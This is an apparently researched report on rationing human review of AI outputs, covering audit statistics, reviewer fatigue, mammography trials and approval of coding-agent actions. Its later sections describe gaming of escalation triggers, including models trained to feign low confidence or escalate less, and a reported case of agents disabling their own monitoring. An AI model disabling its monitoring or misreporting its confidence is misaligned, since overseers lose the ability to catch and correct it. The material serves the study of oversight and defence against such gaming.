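If reviewers audit 300 random accepted cases and find no errors, they can be 95% confident that the error rate among all accepted cases is below about 1%. If the rate were 1% or higher, the chance of finding no errors in 300 cases would be at most 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. If they find one error, the upper limit rises to about 1.6%.

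The ordinary review queue can't provide this information, because the trigger picked its cases for looking suspicious. To estimate the total number of errors, a team has to combine the queue's results with random audits of the other outputs. Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs a day. Reviewers check 90 from the queue and find 38 errors a day. They also audit ten of the other 910 each day and find 13 errors in a month, or 13 in 300 audits. Those 910 outputs then contain about 910 × 13/300, or 39 errors, and the estimated total is 77 a day.

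An overall audit reveals little about the inputs that the training data covers least. If they make up 5% of accepted cases, about 15 of the 300 audits will come from that group. Even if all 15 outputs are correct, the group's error rate could still be as high as about 18%. A team that can identify the group, for example by a distance score, can audit it separately. Sixty audits without an error would show that the group's error rate is below about 5%.

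All of these limits assume that auditors recognise the errors they see. In the experiments in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people missed a larger share of the targets when targets were rarer. In one experiment where 10% of the items were targets, individuals missed more than half of them. Combining several people's judgements reduced misses in most conditions but not in this one, since a majority vote can't correct a mistake that most people make. If auditors miss half the errors, the upper limit on the error rate after 300 audits that find none is about 2% instead of 1%. Audits of accepted cases are especially prone to such misses, because a good trigger leaves few errors among those cases.

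### Two models of a tiring reviewer

Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, take account of how much work a reviewer has already done. Their method, FALCON, assumes that accuracy first improves as the reviewer warms up and then declines. After ρ reviews, the declining part of the curve is

w(ρ) = w_base + (w_peak − w_base) / (1 + e^(k(ρ − m))),

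where w_peak and w_base are the highest and lowest accuracy, k is the steepness of the decline, and m is the number of reviews at its midpoint. With one of the paper's settings and a session of 200 cases, the reviewer starts at 90% accuracy, reaches 100% after ten reviews, and falls to 85% after 75 reviews and 72% after 100. Only cases that the person handles add to ρ, and it returns to zero for the next session.

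Each review then changes the reviewer's accuracy on later cases, much as each new case in a queue affects the cases behind it. FALCON learns from simulated sessions when a review is worth the harm to later ones. Penalties during training keep the share of cases sent to a person near a chosen level. FALCON may send a hard case to a fresh reviewer and leave an equally hard one to the model later in the session.

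How much this helps depends on how fast reviewers tire. On photographs from 100 categories, with training and testing on the same fatigue pattern, FALCON's accuracy averaged over all automation rates was 79.6% when the reviewer hardly tired, compared with 78.8% for the best rival method. When the reviewer tired rapidly, FALCON averaged 72.4% and the best rival 67.4%. All the reviewers were simulated. One test used a decline that an earlier study had measured in radiologists, but applied it to simulated answers about different images. The model also treats every case as equally tiring and leaves out recovery during breaks, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge.

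Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, applies the same idea to people who approve the actions of AI agents. The test set contains 125 actions, such as deleting files or deploying code. Turan labelled 42 of them safe to run automatically and the other 83 dangerous enough to need approval or blocking. A guard based on fixed rules and a language model gives each action a risk score, and actions above a threshold go to one simulated reviewer. The chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous action after ℓ escalations is

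r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)),

where C is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer is perfect for the first 25 escalations, catches half of the dangerous actions at the 50th, and catches only a fifth from the 65th onwards.

| Reviewer's capacity | Best escalation rate | Dangerous actions that pass at the best rate | Dangerous actions that pass if everything is escalated |
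|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

If the guard escalates too few actions, it lets dangerous ones through without review, but escalating too many tires the reviewer, who then approves dangerous ones. At a capacity of 25, escalating everything lets through about 12 more of the 83 dangerous actions than escalating at the best rate.

As Turan says, the result follows from the assumption that the reviewer becomes less reliable. If the reviewer instead missed 40% of dangerous actions throughout, each escalated dangerous action would still have a 60% chance of being caught, and escalating everything would catch the most. A reviewer's poor performance is therefore a reason to escalate less only if more reviews make it worse. The simulation also has only one reviewer. Under the same formula, five reviewers with 25 actions each would catch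 every dangerous action.

### Evidence from people at work

The idea that attention fades comes from the Second World War, when radar operators detected fewer aircraft and submarines after 30 to 45 minutes on watch. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement, and many laboratory experiments have reproduced it. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, looked for it in routine medical work. They followed 360 experts who read mammograms from more than a million women in England and compared readings early and late in unbroken sessions of up to 200 women.

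The experts found cancers at the same rate throughout each session. The share of women they recalled for further tests fell from 4.66% at the start to 3.24% at the 200th woman, with fewer false alarms. The average time per woman fell from 74 to 55 seconds. In half the data, two experts read the same women in opposite orders and both showed the trend, so an unlucky ordering of patients doesn't explain it. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues think the experts became less willing to call something suspicious, which removed mostly false alarms.

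The same change could cause more misses elsewhere. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues discuss a Norwegian study of 148 radiologists in which false alarms fell by 19% over the first 100 cases, but the number of cancers found also fell by 5%. In the study of 197 radiologists that Mou and colleagues cite, by contrast, false alarms were more common late in the morning than early. In a study of 22 airport baggage screeners, performance declined only when images arrived at a high rate. The English experts' performance may have held up so well because they set their own pace and chose their own breaks.

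Results for other kinds of judgement are also mixed. In *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025) fixed their analysis before they saw the data, 231,076 calls to a Swedish medical advice line. Their best comparison used the afternoon hours when shifts overlap. Morning-shift nurses had worked 6.5 hours on average and afternoon-shift nurses about half an hour, and both took calls from the same pool of patients. The nurses who had worked longer were no more likely to give higher urgency ratings or to fall back on their usual rating. In earlier data from the same service, a simple comparison by time of day had shown a pattern that looked like fatigue, but it could have arisen because different patients call at different hours. The researchers didn't check whether the nurses' decisions were right.

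*An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* includes a contrasting study of 605,835 earnings forecasts, which found that financial analysts were less accurate when they issued many in a day. A similar objection applies, since analysts may issue many forecasts on days when companies are hard to predict.

These studies are evidence against assuming a steep decline for every reviewer. They are weaker evidence about people who check an AI system's work, because a mammogram reader searches an image from scratch, while a reviewer of AI outputs often only has to approve a proposal. Such reviewers make many mistakes even when they haven't been working long. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants approved 40% to 67% of the agent actions that went beyond the task, depending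 on the permission system. Exhaustion is an unlikely cause, because the experiment used only seven such actions. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 36 people overseeing a coding agent, who ran generic checks and so missed hidden defects while feeling confident.

Heavy load can also make people stop reviewing, which neither fatigue model includes. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. User review played a part in 105 of them, and in 80 of those the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. When people still approve actions by hand, *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving. If reviewers approve without looking, a system that treats each approval as a correct label would raise its estimate of the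 model's accuracy without evidence.

Turan knows of no measured fatigue curve for people who review agents' actions. An organisation can estimate its own by planting known errors at random points in the day, as airports do when they mix simulated weapons into the images that screeners see. If reviewers catch 80% of errors in the morning and 70% in the afternoon, the organisation would need about 290 planted errors in each half of the day to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, which would take about two months at ten planted errors a day.

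In the meantime, reviewers can start each session with the cases that have the highest expected benefit. This order does little harm if they don't tire, and if they do, they will have reviewed the most important cases while fresh. It also suits the pattern in the English data, because false alarms early in a session do less damage when few of the outputs are correct. The planted errors should still appear in random order, since finding fewer of them late in the day would otherwise show only that the easy cases came last.

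## What happened when working systems rationed human review

Much of the evidence on how to divide reviewers' time comes from simulations. The best data from real caseloads come from breast cancer screening and from AI agents that ask permission before acting.

### A second radiologist for one scan in thirteen

In European screening programmes, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* points out that most of the scans show no sign of cancer and that the programmes are short of radiologists. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether an AI risk score could pick out the scans that need a second reader.

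*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or AI-supported reading. In the AI group, a system called Transpara scored each scan's cancer risk from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the scans that scored 10, and one radiologist read the rest. The radiologists could see the score and, for scans scoring 8 or more, could switch on marks around suspicious spots after looking for themselves.

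The trigger measured the risk of disease, not the model's confidence or how unfamiliar the scan was. When the system produced no score, the scan got the usual two readers. This happened with 368 scans, nearly all because of software failures.

Interval cancers are cancers doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. They are the best available sign of what screening missed. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports both these cancers and sensitivity, the share of all known cancers that screening found.

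| Result | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

With AI support, radiologists found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and raised almost the same number of false alarms. The ratio of the interval-cancer rate with AI-supported reading to the rate without it was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The data ruled out an increase of 20% or more, which was the trial's criterion for accepting AI-supported reading as no worse, but they don't show that it reduced interval cancers.

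The gain in sensitivity is also hard to interpret. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but the rates imply only about 11 fewer interval cancers (about 82, compared with 93 in the other group). Most of the extra cancers would presumably have been found at a later screening or never have caused harm. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in low-grade in situ cancers, the kind most likely to be harmless, but they say only longer follow-up can confirm a benefit.

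It is also unclear how much of the gain came from the way the trial allocated readers. Taking the second radiologist away from 92% of scans can't by itself find more cancers. The extra detections must have come from the marks, the visible scores or the instruction to recall women with the very highest scores unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. The trial tested all of these together, so a programme that copied only the rule for second readings shouldn't expect 29% more cancers. The gain may also depend on practice. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives interim detection rates of 6.1 and 5.1 per 1,000 for the first 80,033 women, a gain of only about 20%. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists were still learning to use the system, though chance could also explain the smaller early gain.

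A Norwegian study shows how well the risk score ranks scans. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, the version of Transpara used in MASAI gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, but to only 45.0% of interval cancers. A newer version raised the first figure to 93.5% and left the second at 44.5%. So the score agreed well with radiologists about the cancers they could see, and gave a lower score to more than half of those they had missed. A rule like MASAI's would not send those scans to a second reader. (Some interval cancers grow quickly and may not have been visible at screening, so no reader could have found them.)

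Radiologists in MASAI found fewer invasive lobular cancers with AI support (31) than without it (40), against the overall trend. The difference could easily be chance, and Hernström and colleagues cite an earlier study that doesn't support the idea that these cancers get low scores. But if a model did score an uncommon type of cancer too low, a risk trigger would miss it.

### Scans that no radiologist reads

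In MASAI, at least one radiologist saw every scan. CoDoC, a system from Google DeepMind and Google Research, lets the model's answer stand alone in some cases. It needs the model's score, the clinician's reading and the confirmed diagnosis for each of a few hundred past cases (Dvijotham and Cemgil, 2023, *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*). From these it learns at which scores clinicians did better than the model, typically those in the middle of the range, and it defers to clinicians on new cases with those scores. This is two-stage learning to defer in which the only information about a new case is the model's confidence.

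On past British mammograms, CoDoC cut false positives by 25% without missing more cancers, and reduced the number of cases clinicians had to read by two thirds. On chest X-rays for tuberculosis, it reduced false positives when paired with three of five commercial AI systems. These results were calculated from old records in which the clinicians' answers were already fixed, so they don't show how clinicians would perform if they received only the difficult scans. CoDoC also never processes the image, so if the model gives an unfamiliar scan an extreme score, CoDoC doesn't send that scan to a clinician.

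A later trial, AITIC, tested a simpler rule in a working screening programme. Its AI system cleared low-risk scans with no human reading, and two radiologists read the others with AI support. Human review again depended on the risk of cancer. Radiologists read about a third of the scans, according to Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*. A summary from France's cancer agency, the Institut national du cancer (2026), reports that radiologists' workload fell by 63.6% and detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women. The summary also reports that the programme recalled 14.8% more women for further tests, and that the trial couldn't show that this increase was within its limit.

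All 31,301 women in AITIC also had a standard double reading, so radiologists read even the scans that the AI system had cleared. This avoided the selective labels problem, which affects most attempts to automate part of a caseload, but it meant that the system saved no work during the trial.

### People who approve almost everything

Coding agents raise the same problem much faster, because one agent can take hundreds of actions in an afternoon. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally needed its user's approval to run commands or change files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93% of these requests, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%.

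A high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless. If 97% of requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer approves 97% of them. Measuring how many dangerous actions reviewers catch requires knowing which actions are dangerous.

Anthropic had a research firm hire 1,053 professional testers for what the testers knew only as a coding study. Once in each session, the experimenters replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command, though approving it ran nothing harmful. The testers refused the command 143 times (13.6%). An automated classifier, given the same commands, blocked 937 (89%).

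For a review budget, the number of dangerous commands people catch that the classifier misses matters more than the total each catches. The classifier let 116 dangerous commands through, and testers had refused only six of those. The programmer Simon Willison notes that the classifier still misses 11%, but asking the same people to approve everything it allowed would have raised the share caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

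Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Turan's simulated reviewer also got worse as requests accumulated, but unlike the testers, it caught everything at first. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the timing of these commands at random, so people who click quickly may also account for part of the decline.

The testers worked in a test environment with nothing of their own at risk, so developers may be more careful with their own files. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result. Its data from real use show a similar pattern but are harder to interpret, because users chose the mode themselves, another model graded the harm, and the figures cover only sessions that Anthropic's safety system had already flagged. Among those sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't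 explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier.

Many users of AI agents stop reviewing each action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Some may have switched from approving actions in advance to watching and stepping in, though the study didn't measure whether they caught more mistakes that way.

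The agent can also ask for help. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask a question in 16.4% of turns and people interrupted it in 7.1%, according to Cosmic, a software company that wrote about the study. The most common reason for stopping was to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while 11% of stops were to get approval or confirmation. These stops depend on the agent's own uncertainty, so nothing prompts it to stop when it is confident but wrong. Anthropic also warns that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments.

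### What replaced blanket approval

In August 2026 Anthropic made its classifier, called auto mode, the default on most of its plans. According to Anthropic's description, the agent can read files and edit within the project unchecked. Other actions pass through a fast filter that errs towards blocking, and a slower check reconsiders whatever the filter flags. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent stops and a person takes over.

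The slower check interrupts users much less often but misses more dangerous actions. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, it cut the false-alarm rate from 8.5% to 0.4%. On 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions, it raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17%. With so few examples, the true miss rate for the slower check could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misclassified the action as approved by the user. Anthropic still recommends careful human review for high-stakes infrastructure.

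OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer, and needs approval to do anything outside it. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, replaced the user's approval with that of a second agent, which considers the likely harm and what the user asked for. They illustrate the result with 10,000 actions:

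- 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval.
- The second agent reviewed the other 720 and approved 713.
- After the seven refusals, Codex found a safer alternative four times and stopped to ask the user three times.

Manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times. At three interruptions per 10,000 actions, a team doing 100 reviews a day could oversee about 330,000 actions a day. But the three cases that reach a person are well chosen only if the two filters before them work well. The second agent caught 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions, and harm done inside the sandbox never reaches it. Trębacz and colleagues also found that it approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had approved. It therefore rarely obstructs requests users would allow, but if users also approve most dangerous requests, agreeing with them is weak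 evidence of safety.

### The same reviewers with fewer cases

Jarmak (2026) argues in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that when human capacity is fixed, reviewing everything doesn't guarantee that reviewers catch more problems. Jarmak cites an experiment on staged misbehaviour by agents, not production work. To test this in the field, an organisation would have the same people, working the same hours, check every case in one period and a selected few in another, and count the errors they catch in each.

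Neither the screening trials nor the agent data make that comparison. MASAI comes closest, since it compared two readers for every scan with two readers for only selected scans. But its AI group had far fewer readings, and the readers had extra help with each one. In the agent data, software took over the decisions instead of choosing cases for people to decide.

The tester study suggests that reducing the number of requests would help only so much. If that number caused all of the decline during a session, sparing people the first 50 requests would raise their catch rate from about 5% to 17%, and they would still miss most of the danger. Changing what people judge may help more. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with 3% of its permission requests. This doesn't show that people catch more errors in plans, since they may reject a plan only because they prefer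 a different one, but they evidently don't approve plans by habit.

### A field trial of training coverage

None of these systems allocated human attention by training coverage, so their results are not evidence for or against doing so.

| System | What the trigger measured | What happened to the other cases |
|---|---|---|
| MASAI | Risk of cancer | One radiologist read them |
| AITIC | Risk of cancer | The AI system cleared them |
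| CoDoC | Model's confidence, compared with clinicians' past accuracy | The model's answer stood, in a simulation |
| Claude Code auto mode | Danger of the action and whether the user had authorised it | The action went ahead |
| Codex Auto-review | Whether the action left the sandbox, then its danger | The action went ahead |
| Claude Code's own questions | The agent's uncertainty | The agent carried on |

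Auto mode treats a destination as unknown, and therefore riskier, when the website or service isn't on the user's list of trusted ones. The model's training data may still contain many examples of it.

Mammography would be a poor place to test training coverage because missed cancers are too rare. Suppose a second radiologist would find a missed cancer in 1.5 of every 1,000 ordinary low-scoring scans and in 3 of every 1,000 unfamiliar ones. Detecting that difference would take about 15,700 second readings of each kind of scan. If unfamiliar scans made up 2% of the total, the trial would need nearly 800,000 women, more than seven times as many as took part in MASAI.

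A caseload with more errors, such as the running example with 80 in 1,000, would be far more practical. The trial could extend the earlier blind trial of distance scores from small groups of cases to whole days of review:

1. Each working day, the organisation picks one of three policies at random. Reviewers check the 100 least confident outputs, or the 80 least confident plus the 20 others farthest from the training data, or the 80 least confident plus 20 others at random.
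2. Reviewers use the same screen every day.
3. A separate team checks random samples of both the reviewed and the unreviewed outputs, to count errors that reviewers missed or introduced.
4. The main result is the harm prevented per hour of review.

In the earlier example, replacing the last 20 cases with unfamiliar ones raised the errors found from 40 to 43 a day. Detecting that increase would take about 40 days under each policy, or more if the number of errors varies a lot from day to day. Comparing only the two sets of 20 cases would take about a week, but it couldn't show whether unfamiliar cases slow reviewers down or make them worse at reviewing the other 80.

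A study could also avoid MASAI's main ambiguity by warning reviewers on screen, for a random half of the unfamiliar cases, that the model has seen few similar examples. If reviewers repair more errors with the warning than without it, the warning itself helps, apart from any benefit of choosing those cases for review.

For coding agents, an easier first step would be to use Anthropic's method of swapping in a dangerous command. Researchers could plant such commands in common and unusual kinds of software project and compare how often people refuse them. If people do no better than the classifier on the unusual projects, sending those cases to people would take up their time without making the agent safer.

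## How escalation triggers are gamed and protected

The screening trials and the studies of coding agents did not account for attempts to manipulate review. In ordinary use, people who gain from a wrong decision have a reason to influence whether a case is reviewed and by whom. The organisation that runs the system may also gain from a false signal, and training can unintentionally make a model overconfident.

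### Outsiders who want a weaker review, or none

Someone who files a false insurance claim wants the model to approve it without human review, so they try to make the claim look ordinary. If they can't avoid review, they may try to get a reviewer who misses more. Other attackers may want to use up the reviewers' time. *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2025) adds that a specialist who charges per case profits if an accomplice steers more cases to them. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 study by Lorenz and colleagues in which attackers who corrupted a classifier's training data made it hand many inputs to its human fallback.

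Someone can also fill the queue to make review of a particular claim less likely. With a budget of 100 reviews, 50 strange but harmless claims at the top of the ranking push out 50 others. Under Saketos and colleagues' rule, which defers less when many questions are waiting, a flood would lead to more of the model's answers being released unchecked.

In the two-stage systems that Montreuil and colleagues study, a separate network, here called the router, chooses between the model and the experts. The router gives each decision-maker a score and picks the highest. An alteration too small for a person to notice can change which score that is. Their defence, SARD, adds a second term to the training loss. In simplified form, the router minimises

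ordinary deferral loss + ν × (largest change in the score gaps that a permitted alteration can cause),

where a permitted alteration moves the input by at most a distance γ, and ν sets the weight on stability. If the best expert leads the next by 0.4 and no permitted alteration changes a gap by more than 0.3, the case still goes to the best expert.

Directly finding the router with the lowest worst-case cost is computationally intractable. Montreuil and colleagues prove that if training brings a related loss close to its minimum, the worst-case cost is also close to the best possible. The proof gives no guarantee for any individual case, and it requires a sufficiently flexible family of routers. It also assumes that alterations stay within γ and don't affect the answers that the model and the experts give.

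The table compares SARD with an ordinary router on three tasks. The last column gives the worst result when the attack steered cases to one chosen decision-maker.

| Task and measure | Router | No attack | General attack | Steered to one expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs in 100 categories, accuracy | Ordinary | 72.8% | 17.2% | 13.4% |
| | SARD | 67.0% | 49.8% | 62.1% |
| House prices, average error (lower is better) | Ordinary | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.41 |
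| | SARD | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| Finding objects in images, precision score | Ordinary | 44.4 | 9.7 | 17.4 |
| | SARD | 43.9 | 39.0 | 39.5 |

Robustness added almost no errors on two of the tasks, but on the photographs it added 58 per 1,000 ordinary inputs. If all errors are equally harmful, SARD makes up for that only when attackers alter more than about 15% of the inputs. If errors on altered inputs do ten times as much harm, that threshold falls to about 1.7%. The experts in these tests were simulated or were other models, and the attacks made only small changes. A dishonest claimant can rewrite the whole claim, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

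### Operators who feign uncertainty

Rabanser and colleagues describe a hypothetical lender that wants to avoid lending to certain people. Refusing them outright might attract a regulator's attention, so the lender marks them as "uncertain" and sends them into a slow review with heavy paperwork, and many give up. They show that a lender can train a model to report low confidence for a chosen group while still predicting correctly, so checking the model's accuracy would not reveal the problem.

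A calibration audit can detect deliberately lowered confidence, because the model is right far more often than its confidence implies. The table shows three of the tests. The last column is the gap between confidence and accuracy among all cases at the confidence level the experimenters targeted.

| Group made "uncertain" | Share of data | Accuracy in group, before and after | Overall calibration error, before and after | Gap at the targeted level |
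|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan applicants under 35 with low credit scores who want to improve their homes | 2.2% | 93.6%, 93.7% | 0.9, 2.9 points | 11.4 points |
| Married people in professional jobs (predicting income) | 8.4% | 76.3%, 76.3% | 1.1, 2.3 points | 9.2 points |
| White men (predicting age from a photograph) | 22.9% | 61.7%, 61.8% | 6.7, 17.3 points | 32.9 points |

For the loan applicants, the overall error rose by only two points because the group is so small. The audit therefore checks each confidence level separately.

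A lender may refuse to show its model to an auditor, and an auditor has no reason to trust scores that the lender reports. A zero-knowledge proof resolves this. It is a cryptographic method by which one party convinces another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The audit works as follows:

1. The lender commits to a model, which it then can't swap for another.
2. The auditor supplies reference cases with known answers.
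3. The lender proves that each confidence score came from the committed model.
4. The lender proves that the gap between confidence and accuracy is below a public limit at every confidence level. The auditor learns only whether the model passed.

The third step isn't enough alone, because a model can have false uncertainty built into its weights and still compute its scores correctly.

The proof took 0.42 seconds per reference case for the loan model, or about seven minutes for 1,000 cases. Rabanser and colleagues estimate 333 seconds per case for the model that predicts age, or almost four days for 1,000 cases. Large language models are far bigger than either.

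The check also depends on how many members of the targeted group are among the reference cases. In every data set, detection got worse as the experimenters removed members of that group. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about 22 of the targeted loan applicants. A failed check doesn't prove intent, because models often become miscalibrated by accident.

Passing the check doesn't prove that the lender treats people fairly, either. If a lender has few records of a group, its model's predictions for that group may really be uncertain. If the lender then escalates inputs that the training data covers thinly, those applicants wait longer than others, just as they would under a dishonest lender. A regulator would also have to compare waiting times and final decisions between groups, and ask why the lender hasn't collected more data.

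### Tests that reward guessing

Language models can learn to answer when they should escalate because of how people grade them. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a chance p of being right then expects p points from answering and none from abstaining, so guessing gives a higher expected score whenever p is above zero. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. Developers choose between models and training methods partly by their scores, which favour guessing, though Kalai and colleagues don't say that tests directly cause false answers.

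*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models on 4,326 factual questions. o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined the rest. Ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers.

A penalty for wrong answers changes the incentive. If a wrong answer costs L points, the expected score from answering is

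p − (1 − p)L,

which is above zero only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence t, the penalty therefore has to be

L = t/(1 − t).

If a correct answer earns 1 point and abstaining earns 0, a wrong answer must lose 3 points for a model to gain from answering only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. A model with an 80% chance of being right then expects to gain 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points by answering, and one with a 70% chance expects to lose 0.2. Thresholds of 50% and 90% need penalties of 1 and 9 points. The 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its formula gives 3. With a penalty of 1, GPT-5-mini scores −4.8 per 100 questions and o4-mini scores −56.2.

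Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question, so that a model can abstain when guessing would do harm and guess otherwise. An organisation can also test its own model this way. If the instructions say to answer only when at least 90% confident, at most about 10% of the answers should be wrong. In the 2026 study, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 all scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so each would have done better by never answering.

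The same study tested a simple trigger. Each model answered a question twice, judged whether the two answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. When the questions didn't mention a penalty, this cut GPT-5's wrong answers from 44% to 14% of questions and its right answers from 49% to 42%. Of every 37 additional answers it withheld, about 30 would have been wrong. That makes the escalations well worth reviewing, but 370 more per 1,000 questions would overwhelm a team that can review 100. A developer who looks only at accuracy would reject the trigger, because accuracy fell by seven points. When the questions stated a penalty, the trigger improved all four models' scores.

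### What happens when training discourages escalation

Escalations cost time and annoy users, so a developer may train a model to make fewer of them. Suppose each escalation costs e points. Answering then scores higher than escalating when

p > (L − e)/(1 + L).

With L = 3, the threshold is 75% if escalation carries no penalty and 50% if the penalty is one point. If the penalty is three points, the threshold is zero and the best policy is never to escalate.

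Training can have the same result even when escalation carries no penalty, because it can penalise only the errors that people find. Suppose an unreviewed output earns 1 point unless someone shows that it is wrong, in which case it loses L points, and people find a share f of the errors. An answer that is sure to be wrong then earns (1 − f) − fL points on average. With L = 3, this is positive whenever people find fewer than 25% of unreviewed errors, so training favours answering even when the answer is sure to be wrong. If people find 10% of the errors, the penalty would have to be 39 points to restore the 75% threshold.

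If the trigger depends on the model's stated confidence, this training may also raise that confidence without making the answers more accurate. Escalations then fall, which looks like progress. A random audit of the unreviewed outputs can show whether the model has really improved. If it has, their error rate shouldn't rise as escalations fall.

An agent with access to its own monitoring can also weaken it. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two such incidents, which OpenAI disclosed in October 2026. The company thinks the behavior may have been "benign" over-persistence, but it has no "satisfying explanation" yet.

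### Signals that are harder to influence

One defence is to compute the trigger outside the model, from the input, the proposed action or a record of what an agent did. Training the model to escalate less then doesn't affect the trigger, as long as developers don't use the trigger's output as a reward. The agent must also not have permission to edit the trigger.

OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a monitor outside the agent that checks its work and can stop some conversations. The monitor doesn't cover every type of request. Because it can miss problems and flag legitimate work, the guide recommends keeping human approval for consequential actions. OpenAI also warns that the monitor runs alongside the agent, so an action may be complete before the monitor flags it. Irreversible actions therefore need a check beforehand, as when Codex asks a second agent for approval. Placing the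 trigger outside the agent offers less protection against outside attackers, since the trigger still reads inputs that they write.

Inputs are harder to disguise when the trigger combines different kinds of signals. An insurer, for example, could use the model's confidence, the claim's distance from the training data, and whether the same bank account appears in other claims. If each signal misses 30% of evasive claims and the misses are independent, only 2.7% get past all three. If the same disguise works against every signal, 30% still do. Three scores from the same network therefore give much less protection than three separate sources of evidence. False alarms also add up. If each signal flags 3% of ordinary claims, together they can flag up to 90 in 1,000, which nearly fills a budget of 100 reviews.

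Limits on escalations per source protect the queue from flooding. If each customer can take up at most five reviews a day, filling 100 places takes 20 accounts instead of one, so the limit helps only if accounts are hard to create. Cases over the limit should wait for a reviewer. If the system released them instead, anyone could escape review by using up their allowance first. An honest source, such as a hospital with a new camera, can also exceed the limit. Someone should investigate the camera once, which takes less time than reviewing its images one by one.

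### The audit rate at which evasion stops paying

A disguise can't lower a case's chance of a random audit. Let G be the gain from evading review, F the penalty on top of losing that gain, q the share of unreviewed cases that people audit, and d the chance that an auditor recognises the deception. Evasion pays on average when (1 − qd)G is greater than qdF, so it stops paying when the audit rate reaches

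q = G / [d(G + F)].

Suppose an exaggerated claim gains $2,000, the penalty is $8,000, and auditors recognise 80% of exaggerated claims. To cancel the expected gain from exaggerating, the audit rate has to be 2,000/(0.8 × 10,000), or 25%. If 910 of the day's 1,000 claims skip the ordinary queue, that means about 228 audits, more than twice the review budget. With ten audits a day, the rate is 1.1%, and the penalty would have to be about $225,000.

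Deterrence takes fewer audits if the audit rate is proportional to the possible gain. If only 40 of the 910 claims are large enough to hide $2,000, ten audits among them reach the 25% rate. If the other 870 could each hide at most $100, they need a rate of only about 1.5%, or another 13 or 14 audits. The insurer can announce these rates, because audits deter only people who believe they happen, but nobody should be able to predict which claims it will pick.

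Audits work better against people who evade review repeatedly. If a repair shop submits 50 false invoices at the 1.1% rate, there is about a 36% chance that an auditor catches at least one, and the insurer can then recheck the other 49. Similarly, having a second person recheck a random share of each specialist's decisions makes it riskier for a specialist to approve cases that an accomplice has steered to them.

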